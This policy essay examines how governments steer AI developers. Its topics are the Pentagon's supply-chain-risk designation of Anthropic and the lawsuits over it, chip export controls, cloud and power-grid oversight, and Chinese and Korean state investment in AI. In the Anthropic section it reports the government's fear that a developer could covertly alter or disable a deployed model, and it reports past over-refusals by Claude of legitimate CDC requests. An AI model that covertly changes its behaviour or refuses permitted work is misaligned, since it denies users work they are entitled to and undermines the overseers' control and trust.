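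At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. But he gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26.

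The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving those that depended on it up to six months. Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". He did not carry out the threat to use the Defense Production Act.

### Two designations and the arguments about them

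The Pentagon based its designation of Anthropic on two laws that let it exclude risky suppliers. Lawfare, a legal affairs site, found only one earlier publicly reported use of either law. Anthropic was the first American company to receive the designation, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
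| Origin | Defence legislation of 2010 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct it covers | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, taking data or other manipulation |
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington |
| Outcome | Unlawful (August 27) | Upheld (September 25) |

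Anthropic sued in both courts on March 9, because the 2018 law sends challenges directly to the D.C. Circuit, as Hickey explained for Lawfare.

In California, the government's reasons came from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He wrote that the company had demanded an approval role in operations. He later explained that Anthropic had suggested officials call for permission if they needed an exception to one of its limits. He also complained that the company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press.

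Anthropic gave evidence that once the Pentagon has installed a model, the company cannot change it, shut it down or see what officials ask it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new version before using it. The government did not rebut this, but argued that it could not trust Anthropic not to secretly train its own moral views into a future model. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that the government's lawyer warned at a hearing in May of a "very real prospect of new red lines".

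That worry has some basis, since tests may miss behaviour that a developer has trained into a model. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. But Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and nothing in the court record suggests that the refusals were deliberate.

Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon could stop buying from it, but its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) argued that the Pentagon should have used its normal procurement powers instead of a law against sabotage by hostile actors.

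### What the courts decided

On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in California issued a preliminary injunction that temporarily blocked Trump's ban, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under section 3252. The injunction left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

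On August 27, Lin granted Anthropic summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had not given it a chance to respond before acting. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the definition of a supply-chain risk, that the Pentagon had not explained what milder measures it had considered, and that Section 3252 gave Hegseth no power to stop military contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Lin rejected a separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

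The D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation on September 25 by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude under the 2018 law when it trains the model not to do certain tasks. The law looks at "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Section 3252 requires an adversary, so the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusion that Anthropic was not one.

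Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should mean something hostile or deceptive, like the words around it. Otherwise, she argued, the government could exclude any contractor for enforcing lawful restrictions in good faith. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* gives the example of a software company that could now be a supply-chain risk because it has the ordinary ability to cut off customers who don't pay.

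The courts also disagreed about why the government had acted. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon had accepted the same two restrictions for two years, and that Hegseth threatened the designation only after the dispute became public. On March 4, after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here". Lin concluded that the government was seeking a deal while publicly punishing Anthropic for its criticism. The D.C. majority concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. It noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without retaliation, and that the Pentagon had kept negotiating after the company published articles calling for limits on AI.

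Amodei's statement of February 26 was both a refusal and a public criticism, so the timing does not settle the question. Lin's explanation fits the February announcements better, because a dispute over one clause hardly required a ban on all commercial dealings with the company. The D.C. majority's explanation is more plausible for the narrower designation it was reviewing.

Neither dispute is over. On October 13, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one covering every contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on November 18. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels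 Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In California, the government's Ninth Circuit appeal against the March injunction has been on hold since April and was still pending in October.

For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in Pentagon work, while other agencies can still buy it. It is less clear whether a contractor may use Claude in a system that indirectly supports a military contract, such as an accounting system. National Law Review predicts that some contractors will drop Anthropic entirely as a precaution, which would extend the exclusion beyond what the law requires.

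### What exclusion achieved

Within a few days, the government treated Anthropic as both essential to national security and a danger to it. Lin thought this undermined the claim that officials feared sabotage. The Defense Production Act would have kept Anthropic's work in military systems, while the designation removed it. The two views of Anthropic are not strictly contradictory, since a government can depend on a supplier it does not trust, but officials who really expected sabotage would have had little reason to make the same engineers supply a model for the armed forces.

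Their later behaviour also fits poorly with that fear. In April, after the injunction, the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

The exclusion hurt Anthropic but did not give the Pentagon a version of Claude that it could use for any lawful purpose. It may have more effect on other developers, which now know what could happen if they refuse. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment. A small company might give in more easily than Anthropic, whose reported valuation rose above $900 billion after the exclusion.

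### Who decides how the military uses a model

The government replies that elected officials, not suppliers, should control military operations. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces, but they have no say over who runs Anthropic. A company could also add new limits later for commercial or political reasons, and an officer cannot wait for its permission during an operation.

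Anthropic agreed that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and Amodei said the company had never objected to a particular operation. Michael claimed that an Anthropic executive had questioned one use of Claude, but Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

The argument about democratic control gives the Pentagon a good reason to refuse a contract with Anthropic's limits and buy from another company. It does not justify forcing a company to sell a product for uses it considers unsafe, or punishing it for refusing. Congress, which is also elected, could settle the matter by writing rules on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Those rules would then limit what an "any lawful use" clause permits, whichever company supplied the model.

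## Control of chips, cloud services and electricity

Besides putting pressure on developers through licences and contracts, a government can control the supply of chips, rented servers and electricity, which every frontier developer needs in huge quantities.

### Why compute is easier to control than ideas

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, gave the first full account of why compute suits regulation. Compute is detectable, because a large training run needs thousands of chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power. It is excludable, because a seller can refuse to hand over a chip, whereas nobody can take back a published method. It is quantifiable, because officials can count chips and look up how fast each one runs. Finally, very few companies can make the best chips. The researchers rated the other things a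 developer needs in the same way:

| Input | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but the contrast seems right. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that two countries control about 90 percent of the computing power for frontier systems, so most other governments have little to withhold. The exceptions include the Netherlands and Taiwan, which each host a supplier that nobody can yet replace.

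### Export licences and the AI Diffusion Rule

Since October 2022, companies have needed a US licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides on applications. Its rules also cover chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, because the factories there use American technology.

BIS measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

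Companies can design chips that fall just below a precise limit. The first rules also set a limit on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, so Nvidia slowed that connection and sold the modified chip in China as the H800. BIS extended the rules to cover the H800 in October 2023, and Nvidia then designed the weaker H20.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have extended chip export licensing to the whole world. It put countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close partners could buy chips freely, and countries under a US arms embargo could buy almost none. Most other countries, including India and Poland, each had a cap of 790 million TPP (total processing performance) through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Approved cloud companies could build beyond the caps, but American ones had to keep at least half of their AI computing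 power in the United States and could put no more than 7 percent in any one middle-group country.

The caps never took effect. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally rescinded most of it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rescission also removed a category for controlling model weights. The rule would have come closer than any earlier measure to rationing compute worldwide. Nobody knows whether countries in the middle group would have accepted it or looked for Chinese suppliers.

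### The government's share of China sales

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15 percent of their revenue from exports of the H20 and a similar AMD chip. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 export-control law bars the Bureau of Industry and Security from charging a fee for considering a licence application. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exported cargo because it rose with the cargo's value rather than the cost of the service. A share of revenue seems open to the same objection, since it rises with the value of the chips sold.

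The government could defend the deal by saying that the companies had agreed to pay, though this defence is weak if they could not get a licence otherwise. Companies that wanted the licences still had little reason to sue. The deal raised hardly any money. Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales in the quarter to October 2025 because large Chinese orders never came.

The government used a tariff for the more powerful H200, which Trump approved for sale in December 2025. The chips had to travel from Taiwan to China through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). A charge on imports avoids a direct conflict with the ban on export taxes, although a court might ask why chips bound for China entered the country at all. If Nvidia adds a $25 tariff to the price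 of a $100 chip, the tariff is 20 percent of the final $125 price, the top of Mint's estimate of 15 to 20 percent of proceeds.

A more basic problem with both arrangements is that the expected payment to the Treasury gives officials a reason to approve a sale even if it would help the Chinese military, and the payment does not make such a sale safer.

Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists other conditions of the H200 licences. Independent laboratories in the United States had to test the chips, buyers had to screen their own customers, and sales to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use.

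### How many chips reached China

Very few Nvidia H200 chips had arrived in China by July 2026, although more buyers held licences, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August. Each company could reportedly buy up to 100,000, but most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

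In the quarter to October 25, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper family, which includes the H200. The 25 percent tariff on those sales would have been at most about $600 million. Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each. About 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. The number in Hong Kong is about twelve times the cap the Diffusion Rule would have set for India.

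On November 17, Nvidia announced that it had stopped these shipments but did not explain why. Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, but by then China was restricting purchases more tightly than the US was, because Beijing wanted its companies to buy domestic chips.

### What cloud providers can see

A cloud company can cut off a customer within hours, while a chip that has left the country is hard to recover. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments use cloud companies as intermediaries, much as they use banks to combat money laundering. Providers would protect model files from theft, check customers' identities and claims, keep records of who uses large amounts of computing, report large training runs to the government, and cut off customers that break the rules.

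Cloud providers already have much of the information because they need it for billing. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 90 days. The chips could perform about 7.7 × 10²⁵ calculations at full speed, or about 3 × 10²⁵ at a more realistic 40 percent. Without reading the customer's code, the provider can tell that the job could pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but could not reach the 10²⁶ threshold in Biden's 2023 order. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably also learn to distinguish training a model from running one by how the hardware behaves. Without access to the customer's code and data, providers could not tell what data went into the model or whether the developer had run a particular safety test.

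A customer could hide a large run by dividing it among four providers, each of which would see less than 10²⁵ calculations. To detect this, a regulator would have to add up their reports. Google and Microsoft would also have a conflict of interest, because they would learn about the training plans of companies whose models compete with their own. Some developers own their data centres, so Heim and colleagues want the same duties to apply when a company uses its own chips.

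### What the law now asks of them

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained very capable models. It had not finished the rule when Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI a year later. A California bill, SB 1047, would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a frontier model, and to be able to shut off those customers' computing. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

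The strongest duties now come from a US export rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips had been renting them in Malaysia, Singapore and other nearby countries. Under the rule, suppliers need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies that are based, or have a parent company, in China, Macau or some 20 other countries. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for American companies that report their shipments.

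Exporters must keep records of how the data centre checks who owns its customers. If the data centre will not provide enough information, exporters must resolve the problem before shipping (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). A data centre that later starts renting to a Chinese company needs a licence even for chips it already has. Data centres already renting to Chinese companies have until February 17, 2027 to get one.

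The rule may not survive a court challenge because, like the Fable 5 directive, it raises the question of whether remote use counts as an export. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had itself advised that supplying computing capacity was not an export, and had supported the Remote Access Security Act. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rules already prohibited this kind of renting. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) finds that claim hard to reconcile with how BIS enforced the rules, and the claim would mean that many data centres had been breaking the law for three years without knowing it.

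The rule is much narrower than the system Heim and colleagues proposed. It requires data centre operators to find out whether a customer is Chinese, but it does not cover an American developer that trains a dangerous model in Virginia.

### Grid connections and permits

Data centres need permission from people who may have no interest in AI. A utility must agree to connect the building, the grid operator studies whether power lines and power stations can handle the load, and local officials issue planning and air-pollution permits. An Nvidia H100 chip uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, counting its share of the server and cooling, so a 100-megawatt connection can supply about 70,000 of them. A state that refuses or delays the connection limits the number of chips a company can run.

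A Texas law of June 2025 makes this rationing more deliberate. New users of at least 75 megawatts must pay $100,000 or more for a first study and disclose whether they have requested a similar connection elsewhere in the state. This discourages companies from reserving power in several places for one data centre. The grid operator can also cut power in an emergency to large users that connected after 2025.

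In August 2026 Texas went further and introduced a pause with exemptions. The exemptions in any such pause determine who can still build. Regardless of how careful a developer is, an exemption for projects with their own power stations favours companies that can afford gas turbines, and one for projects with signed contracts favours those that reached the queue first.

Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019. In 2023 it picked four projects from more than 20 applications to share about 80 megawatts, using criteria that included energy efficiency and benefits to the economy. A government could add security or safety conditions to a competition like this, and developers would have a strong reason to meet them where power is scarce.

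But electricity is a blunt way to control AI. A 75-megawatt threshold corresponds to about 50,000 H100s, roughly 70 times the limit in the export rule. The utility also cannot easily tell whether a building is training a model or streaming films, and a refusal does not affect data centres already running.

### Rationing compute directly

A government could also control computing power directly. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international register of AI chips, limits on how many chips can work together, and hardware that blocks large training runs until several parties approve them. They disagree about which of these would be desirable, and some of the technology does not exist yet. They also warn that such controls could expose trade secrets and concentrate power among those who run them.

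*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes tradable allowances, modelled on those for carbon emissions, to save energy and help smaller companies rather than to prevent dangerous models. Each company's free allowances would equal the amount of computing it does, multiplied by a benchmark for the energy each unit of computing should use and by an adjustment for special cases. Companies could sell unused allowances or save them for a later year.

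Suppose North and South each plan 100 units of computing. North uses 0.8 megawatt-hours per unit and South uses 1.2. The regulator sets the benchmark at 0.9, 90 percent of their average, and makes no adjustments. One allowance covers one megawatt-hour.

| | North | South | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity needed for 100 units | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Free allowances | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Units of computing without trade | 100 | 75 | 175 |
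| Units of computing with trade | 100 | 83.3 | 183.3 |

North has ten allowances to spare. If each unit of computing earns $60,000, an extra allowance is worth $50,000 to South, because it covers 0.83 of a unit. At a price of $30,000, South spends $300,000 on the ten allowances and earns $500,000 from them. North would not sell more than ten, because it earns $75,000 from each allowance it uses. The two companies use 10 percent less electricity than they had planned, and South has a reason to buy more efficient chips.

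Bornstein and Bedi also offer a proof that companies would do less computing under their scheme. In it, *a* is the cost of a unit of computing, *b* is the price of an allowance that covers that unit, and *k* is how quickly performance improves with more computing. The best amount of computing for a company falls from *(k/a)*^(1/(*k*+1)) to *(k/(a+b))*^(1/(*k*+1)). If *k* is 1 and both costs are 0.01, it falls from 10 units to about 7.

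The proof treats a company's allowances as fixed, but under the formula they grow with the computing it does. In the example, North gets 0.9 allowances for every extra unit of computing and uses only 0.8, so it can sell the difference and has a reason to compute more. Basing allowances on past years would delay this effect without removing it. A regulator that wanted to limit the total would have to set it first and then divide it up.

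The scheme also leaves out training, because Bornstein and Bedi fear that capping it would damage research. The scheme would therefore do little to stop a company from building a dangerous model.

### Where control leaks

Every limit on computing weakens as developers find methods that need less of it. If the computing needed for a given ability halves every eight months, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations today will take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in two years. Export controls may speed this up. Bornstein and Bedi argue that the chip shortage pushed the Chinese company DeepSeek to find more efficient ways to train and run its models. The leading developers can use the same methods on far more chips, so controls may still preserve their lead, but controls are much less reliable for keeping a particular dangerous ability out of reach.

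Smuggling is harder to measure. A recent study found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open models that suggest training on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*. This fits earlier claims by US officials. But even if the patterns correctly identify the chips, they would not show whether the models were trained on chips smuggled into China or rented abroad.

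Chip rental was probably a large business. According to The Vanguard USA, the investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rules might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, although Nvidia expects other customers to take the chips. The rule still has some gaps. A Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected data centres without passing the limit at any of them. It would struggle to train one large model that way, but it could run a finished one. The rule also exempts systems that recommend products or videos, although the chips that run them can do other work.

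Companies can avoid relying on the grid by generating their own power. xAI ran gas turbines at its Memphis data centre before it had an air permit for them, and the county approved 15 turbines in July 2025. Officials keep some control through pollution permits and gas pipelines, but they can no longer use the long wait for a grid connection, their strongest means of delay.

Rules based on training also miss the computing companies use to run models. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that an average ChatGPT query takes about 8 × 10¹⁴ calculations. At 2.5 billion queries a day, that comes to roughly 7 × 10²⁶ a year, or 70 times the EU's training threshold. Many newer models also give better answers when they work longer on a problem, so a model trained below the threshold can become more capable afterwards. A cloud provider could notice a customer running a model on thousands of chips, but it would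 have much more trouble finding a stolen or openly published model on a few machines. Sastry and colleagues accept that control of compute works poorly in such cases.

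## State planning and directed investment

Most of the controls described so far restrict AI developers or slow the supply of what they need. Governments also want more chips, data centres and models, and some set targets for these and use public money, state-owned companies and purchasing rules to meet them. China does this on the largest scale.

### From the Five-Year Plan to a data centre

The computing chapter of China's 15th Five-Year Plan, in the English translation of EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, calls for national clusters of data centres, feasibility studies for very large ones, government purchase and leasing of computing, and nationwide scheduling of who uses it. The chapter sets no figures. It mainly signals what Beijing will reward, and ministries, provinces and state companies then write more detailed plans of their own.

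AI Plus, an August 2025 policy for spreading AI through the economy, aims for more than 70 percent adoption of AI devices and agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. The definition of adoption is fairly loose, so officials have room to declare success.

The State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC) passes the goals down to the companies owned by the central government, which it oversees. In January 2026 its vice-chairman said that the commission would write an AI strategy for these companies and speed up work on computing clusters that use Chinese technology (Zhong, 2026, *Central SOEs key engines of 'AI Plus' industrial push*). In February its chairman told them to invest more in computing and to plan it together with electricity (Ren, 2026, *AI sector urged to better serve overall development*). Neither announcement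 included a figure for computing investment. The companies set their own budgets, and in 2025 they spent 1.1 trillion yuan on research and development (a dollar buys about seven yuan). China Mobile alone had planned to spend 37.3 billion yuan on computing that year.

The state also plans where data centres are built. In 2022 the central planning agency launched "East Data, West Compute", which uses eight national hubs to steer data centres towards western regions with cheap land and power. City governments and companies then build them. In Chongqing, the city coordinates the site and the retailer JD is the main private partner, according to *Navigating the AI-Energy Nexus with Geopolitical Insight* (2025). The delay between eastern and western hubs is under 20 milliseconds, according to Chinese government statistics, which is too short for a chatbot user to notice and matters even less for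 training.

Cities also subsidise data centre customers through compute vouchers, which pay part of a start-up's bill for rented chips. According to the Financial Times, at least 17 cities had promised vouchers by early 2024, typically worth $140,000 to $280,000 each. Vouchers have an advantage over construction grants because they don't fund data centres that nobody wants to use.

| Instrument | Date | Sum in yuan |
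|---|---|---|
| National chip fund, phase I | 2014 | 138.7 billion |
| National chip fund, phase II | 2019 | about 204 billion |
| National chip fund, phase III | May 2024 | 344 billion |
| National AI fund | January 2025 | 60 billion |
| Direct investment in the eight hubs | 2022 to mid-2024 | over 43.5 billion |
| Shanghai's compute vouchers | 2025 | 600 million |
| Shanghai's latest batch of industry sub-funds | January 2026 | 4.71 billion |
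| State Grid's investment plan | 2026 to 2030 | up to 4 trillion |

Adding these amounts up would be a mistake. State Grid's money is mostly for ordinary power lines, and all of the AI fund's 60 billion yuan came from phase III of the chip fund, according to TMTPost's *China's National AI Fund Signals Strategic Shift*.

### The chip fund and the guidance funds

China's national chip fund, usually called the Big Fund, buys shares in chip companies. The finance ministry is the largest investor in phase III, and the other investors include state banks and investment firms linked to local governments (Fortune, 2024). The earlier phases mostly paid for factories. Phase III has moved towards advanced packaging, chipmaking equipment, materials and computing chips (TrendForce, 2026, *China's Big Fund Phase III Pivot*), where foreign suppliers have the most power over China. In June 2026 the Big Fund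 became the third-largest shareholder of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker (Cao, 2026, *China's Big Fund becomes SMIC's third-largest shareholder after record buyout*).

Local governments use guidance funds, which invest in other funds instead of in companies. The city puts up part of the money, and a professional manager raises the rest and picks companies in industries the city has named. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai boosts key industries with new fund investments* (2026) reports that three city funds planned to put 4.71 billion yuan into 17 sub-funds for chips, medicine and AI, with a combined size of 22.89 billion. Other investors would therefore supply nearly four yuan for each yuan from the city funds. Some of that money may also be public, since state banks, insurers and other cities invest in such funds too, so the ratio is a poor measure of how much private money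 the city attracted.

Cities also buy shares in companies directly. Hefei first invested 10 million yuan in the memory-chip maker CXMT in 2016, when the company had no products or customers. CXMT raised $8.6 billion on the Shanghai stock market in the summer of 2026, according to City News Service's *China Industrial Support Turns to Equity Investment From Cash Splash*.

Hefei is the usual example of success, but other cases have gone badly. In Wuhan, a company called HSMC promised a chip factory costing 128 billion yuan, ran out of money and dismissed its staff in 2021 without having made a commercial chip. In 2022 anti-corruption investigators detained several people who had run the Big Fund, including its former president. Nobody has published a full account of the returns on all these funds, so it is hard to say whether the gains from investments like Hefei's cover the losses from those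 like Wuhan's.

### Rules that favour Chinese chips

A domestic chip industry also needs customers. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a Stanford University project's collection of expert comments on the plan, Charles Sun describes how the state creates this demand. The finance ministry has proposed deducting 20 percent from the price of domestic products when officials compare bids. A Chinese server priced at 120 would count as 96 and beat a foreign one at 100. A Chinese supplier could charge up to 25 percent more than a foreign one and still win. Some data centres that use Chinese AI chips also reportedly get their electricity at half price.

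Reuters reported in November 2025 that Beijing had told new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips, and that projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove foreign chips.

Sun notes that Zhipu, a Beijing developer, adapted its models to Huawei and Cambricon chips before the plan was final, because public-sector contracts effectively required it. But preferring domestic chips hurts developers if those chips are worse. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had delayed a model after repeatedly failing to train it on Huawei chips, and had returned to Nvidia chips for training. Its April 2026 model, V4, runs on Huawei chips, so some of the trouble may have been temporary.

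### Capacity, idle data centres and missing chips

Construction went ahead, and China's industry ministry counted 788 exaflops of AI computing in June 2025 (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second). That is equivalent to about 800,000 H100 chips, based on the H100's speed on 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI's middle estimate for Anthropic alone six months later was 1.2 million, although the two figures come from quite different methods.

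Much of this capacity stood idle. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025 that local governments and companies had announced more than 500 AI data centre projects in 2023 and 2024, and cited Chinese media claims that up to 80 percent of the new computing was unused. Reuters later reported utilization of 20 to 30 percent. The National Data Administration's figure for the eight hubs in mid-2024 was higher, at about 63 percent, but it is the share of racks with equipment in them, including racks whose chips nobody is renting.

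At the same time, Chinese developers complained that they could not get enough good chips. Many of the idle centres had older or mixed chips, poor networking or a remote site, while a frontier developer needs thousands of identical fast chips working together. A US official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei has an interest in a higher figure and Washington perhaps in a lower one, but even if the true number was twice the estimate, Huawei would have made fewer chips than the 600,000 Nvidia H200s that later sat in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval.

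The new plan is partly meant to fix problems the old one created. Kendra Schaefer, in DigiChina's forum, reads its call for "orderly" construction as Beijing taking back control over where data centres go, and the national scheduling network as a way to send work to idle ones. Scheduling should help with small jobs, but it cannot turn twenty small centres with different chips into one large training cluster.

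### Who financed DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot

DeepSeek owes little to any of these programmes. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 as an offshoot of his hedge fund, and it took no outside money until June 2026. In that first round it raised about 51 billion yuan, including around 20 billion from Liang. The national AI fund had planned to lead the round but put in only about $150 million, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. That was about 2 percent of the total.

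Under the deal's unusual terms, outside investors had to join a partnership that Liang manages, with no votes and no right to sell for five years. Only the state fund invested directly and kept its votes (The Decoder, 2026, *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*). But its $150 million bought only about 0.3 percent of a company worth over $50 billion, which is too small a stake to decide a vote by itself.

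State investors had a bigger part in DeepSeek's second funding round, in autumn 2026. The company raised 105.5 billion yuan at a valuation of 615.5 billion, a Chinese record for one AI funding round, according to World Journal's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄*. Tencent and the battery maker CATL were among the largest investors, and the state-owned China Mobile and China Telecom also joined. The state provided over a fifth of the money according to World Journal, and 27 percent according to BGR's *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?*. The new investors together got about 17 percent of DeepSeek, so the state's part of that is roughly 3.4 to 4.6 percent of the company.

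Liang gave up very little in the fundraising. Most of the investors again have no vote, and they received limited information and had little room to negotiate the terms. Some state investors stayed out because of the deal's structure. Liang's stake fell from 81.65 to 67.4 percent, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026), which still leaves him in full control.

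Zhipu relied more on the state. In March 2025 alone, state-backed investors in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put in about 1.8 billion yuan, and each city wanted some of Zhipu's business. Zhipu listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, grew mainly on money from Alibaba and other private investors, and by late 2026 investors in its funding rounds valued it at $35 billion, according to City News Service's *DeepSeek Nears Massive 100 Billion Yuan Funding Round* (2026).

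### Steering, or nationalization in all but name?

The Cairo Review argues that Beijing steers its AI developers rather than seizing them because a takeover would destroy what makes them useful. This would explain why a state with so much power over business would accept Liang's terms. Good AI researchers want freedom to experiment, contact with colleagues abroad and a share of the rewards. A developer that lost its best people and had to report to a ministry could fall behind even with priority access to state computing power. Official documents repeatedly mention pay, talent and support for private companies, which suggests that officials share this concern. The new plan also promises leading companies more freedom to choose technical approaches on state-funded projects.

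Nobody has tested the argument, since China has not taken over a leading developer. It also depends on researchers having somewhere to go. Press reports in 2025 described travel restrictions on some DeepSeek staff, and a state can make it hard for researchers to leave the country by controlling their passports. But it can't force them to have good ideas, and discouraged researchers can still move to less demanding jobs within China.

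Many American analysts think these companies are effectively nationalized, and they have a case. The state decides which chatbots the public may use, holds board seats at some internet companies through special 1 percent stakes, and can withhold imported chips, as it did with the H200s. A founder who needs these permissions will hesitate to refuse the state's requests, however much of the company he owns.

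The evidence from DeepSeek's funding rounds contradicts the view that officials already run the company. If they did, the state fund probably would not have had to settle for a fraction of the stake it wanted, and state investors would not have walked away over the terms. The Cairo Review also finds no evidence that Chinese AI developers are deeply involved with the military, though there is such evidence for American developers. DeepSeek seems to be a private company that has so far avoided a serious conflict with the government, though it would probably lose if one occurred.

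### Support that a company can lose

A developmental state, as usually defined, steers private companies towards industrial goals and makes its help depend on results. In South Korea, the classic example, the government controlled the banks in the 1960s and 1970s and gave cheap loans to companies that met export targets. Exports were a good test because foreign customers had no political reason to buy Korean goods. Alice Amsden argued in *Asia's Next Giant* (1989) that this discipline explained why Korean subsidies built industries while similar subsidies elsewhere were wasted. China's funds, by contrast, rarely cut off a favoured company quickly.

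South Korea is trying something similar with AI models. In August 2025 the science ministry chose five teams from 15 applicants to build a national model: Naver, SK Telecom, LG, NC AI and the start-up Upstage. The teams could get chips, data and help with hiring. The goal was to reach at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models, and the ministry planned to review the teams about every six months until two were left.

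The first review, in January 2026, removed two teams instead of one. NC AI had the lowest score. Naver scored well enough to continue, but the judges disqualified it because its model used components from Alibaba's Qwen without retraining them. The ministry then reopened a place. Naver declined to compete for it, and the ministry gave it to Motif, a start-up.

So the threat was real, even for one of the country's largest internet companies. But the Naver decision also shows a conflict between choosing a model that works and choosing one that is entirely Korean. A Korean hospital would care about the first, while the judges had to consider both. Benchmarks are also a weaker test than exports, because a team can tune a model to score well on them.

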